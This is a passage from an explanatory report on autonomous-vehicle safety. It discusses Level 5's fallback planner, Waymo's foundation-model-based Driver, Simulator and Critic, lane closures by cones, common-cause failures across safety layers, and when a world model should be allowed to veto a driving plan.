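On the road, with safety drivers on board, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time over more than 150 miles. This distance is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car would have about a 50% chance of driving 150 miles without a collision, even with nobody to intervene. Niendorf and Agon (2021), in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, report that the learned policy became the default on Level 5's cars in San Francisco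 and Palo Alto, but they don't give a crash rate.

### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's design, which the company described in December 2025, uses learned models for more of the layers. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator creates situations for training and testing it, and the Critic looks for poor driving in the records. Waymo builds all three from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. It adapts this network to each task, then trains smaller networks to reproduce the results, because the large ones are too slow to run in a car and need too much computing to run over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

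After a drive, the Critic flags behaviour that could have been better. Waymo generates improved alternatives, trains the Driver on them, and tests the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. The company releases the update only after a separate safety review.

During the drive, one part of the Driver combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. The network also predicts what other road users will do, generates paths for the car, and produces signals for checking those paths. A separate validation layer then verifies the path. It can check the path against specific objects and roads because the network represents them explicitly,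 as well as in its internal numbers.

Waymo calls the whole foundation model a world model, so in Waymo's system a world model contributes directly to decisions on the road. The company doesn't disclose what the validation layer checks, how often it rejects a path, or how many crashes it prevents, so there is no equivalent of Level 5's comparison with and without the fallback.

### One lane closed by cones

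A freeway lane that a road crew has just closed with hand-placed cones could get past every layer of protection. The same kind of hazard got Waymo's driverless cars barred from California's freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the company's earlier attempt to fix the problem.

Real data can show how closures look in different places and weather. But recordings of human drivers contain almost no examples of getting out of a closed lane, since the drivers rarely enter one. Advance notice of planned roadworks also helps, and Waymo's remedy included making better use of it. But it can't cover a crew that starts early or closes a lane after a crash.

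A *world model* can simulate closures for practice. During a drive, however, an accurate prediction might still lead to the wrong choice. A closed lane is often empty, so the model may correctly predict that the car can use it for the next few seconds without hitting anything, as Waymo's cars did. A planner that scored only collisions and progress might therefore choose the closed lane, unless the model also predicted that a worker could step out from behind a lorry.

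The *policy* may not recognise that the cones mark a closed lane, or it may recognise the closure and enter the lane anyway to avoid something else. NHTSA's report gives both as causes.

A *runtime safety checker* based only on RSS's following distance would not reject a path into an empty lane. A simple check for collisions with the cones would also allow it. If the cones stand 40 metres apart, a five-metre car travelling at 30 metres per second has more than a second to pass between them. Level 5's checker could reject the path for leaving the drivable surface, and a control barrier function could treat the row of cones as an edge, but both would work only if the perception software had recognised that the separate cones marked a closed lane.

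A *human supervisor* would probably notice the signs and flashing lights. A passenger did in May, when his Waymo drove through a construction zone in the San Francisco area. He told CBS News that the car "sped up" with police in the distance. He recognised the danger but had no way to take control. Waymo's remedy made its remote staff better able to help once a car enters a construction zone, but someone or something has to alert them in time.

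*Limits on speed and place* can help even when the car isn't sure what it is looking at. Waymo's updated software slows the car if it detects that it may be in a construction zone. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, halving the speed from 30 to 15 metres per second cuts the braking distance from 64 metres to 16. But the car still has to suspect that it is in one of these zones. California's ban on driverless freeway operation protects freeway workers without requiring the car to detect anything, but it also rules out the whole freeway service.

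### Do layers multiply safety?

If three layers each missed one hazard in 100 and their misses were independent, together they would miss only one in a million. But their misses may not be independent. If the perception software doesn't recognise that cones have closed a lane, the policy may enter the lane, the checker may allow it, and the car may not slow down.

Suppose a share β of each layer's misses has a cause that defeats all n layers at once, and the rest are independent. If each layer misses a share p of hazards, all of them miss

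β·p + ((1 − β)·p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and three layers, this is 0.001 plus less than a millionth. About one hazard in 1,000 gets past all three layers, a thousand times as many as the simple multiplication gives.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
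| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When 10% of the misses have a common cause, adding a fourth layer barely helps, but reducing that share to 1% makes three layers about ten times better. Developers may therefore gain more from making the existing layers less alike than from adding another.

Layers can fail together if they share sensors. If glare hides the cones from the only camera, no software that relies on that camera can respond to them. Layers can also fail together if they share training data, because a policy and a world model trained on the same recordings will both lack examples of situations that nobody recorded. Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic could have this problem because they share a foundation model. If that model represents a type of road closure incorrectly, the Simulator might generate it wrongly, the Driver might miss it on the road and the Critic might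 not flag the failure. Separate training for each task and the validation layer may reduce the overlap, but Waymo hasn't published how much.

The RSS sensing argument is also sensitive to failures with a common cause. If these made up 1% of the failures in its two subsystems, both subsystems would fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, roughly 300 times as often as the target allows.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some hazards are hard for all of them. Suppose 2% of hazards are hard, each layer has a 50% chance of missing a hard one, and no layer misses an easy one. Each layer then misses one hazard in 100. The chance that three layers all miss a hard hazard is one in eight, so together they miss one hazard in 400.

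Extra cars also don't count as extra layers, because they run the same software. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

A developer can measure the overlap by running all the layers on the same hazards and counting how often they all fail. As with the lane closures, showing that the joint miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 varied hazards with no joint miss, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. To claim a rate lower than it can test, the developer needs evidence that the layers fail for different reasons.

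### Should a world model have a veto?

A world model can have three degrees of influence on a moving car. In an offline role, it helps train and test the policy but makes no decisions on the road. If it has a vote, its predictions help choose between plans. If it has a veto, it can stop the car from carrying out a plan.

The case for using a world model on the road is that fixed rules can't anticipate everything, and rules that assume the worst make a car drive too cautiously. Level 5's fallback increased passive driving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a car would block traffic if it changed lanes only where nobody else had to adjust. A world model can estimate whether the driver behind will make room. It can also make predictions about the scene in front of the car, which offline tests may not have included. In the simulated tests described earlier, using a world model to choose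 between two policies' plans scored much better than always following either policy.

The argument against relying on a world model is that it has to evaluate whatever the policy proposes, including actions unlike any in its training data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator may predict one policy's accident rate accurately and still fail on a new policy. The new policy might, once in 100 million decisions, do something strange that confuses human drivers. If the simulator doesn't include their confusion, its accuracy on the first policy doesn't carry over to the new one. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the policy. This is a strong objection to using a world model as the only proof of safety. It is weaker when the model only compares a few ordinary plans over the next few seconds and a separate checker limits the damage.

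False alarms are also a problem for a veto. A model that checks ten plans a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe plan in 10,000, it will interrupt the drive 3.6 times an hour. If the other layers let a dangerous plan through once in 1,000 hours, there will be 3,600 false vetoes for every dangerous plan the model could catch. Requiring several rejections in a row would help, but less than if the errors were independent, because a model that misjudges a scene will probably misjudge it again a tenth of a second later.

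A world model used only offline therefore needs the least evidence. It is useful if training with it improves the policy in real tests, and those tests can expose the model's mistakes before the public depends on the result. If the model helps choose the car's plan on the road, the developer should also show that its rankings lead to better driving than the policy's own choices. Shadow mode can help, since the car can compare each prediction with what happens next, though only for the action it took. The model should choose only among plans that the checker has already accepted, so that a wrong prediction is more likely to delay the car than cause a crash.

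A veto is justified when refusing is safe and causes little disruption, the developer has measured how often the model raises false alarms, and the model's errors differ enough from those of the other layers to add protection. A car waiting to make an unprotected left turn meets the first condition, because if the model wrongly predicts that an oncoming driver will speed up, the veto delays the car by only a few seconds. Once the car is crossing the lane, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing, so the same prediction should influence the choice between escape routes but not stop the car automatically. In either case, the model should not be able to approve a gap that the checker has rejected, because its prediction that the other driver will yield may be wrong.
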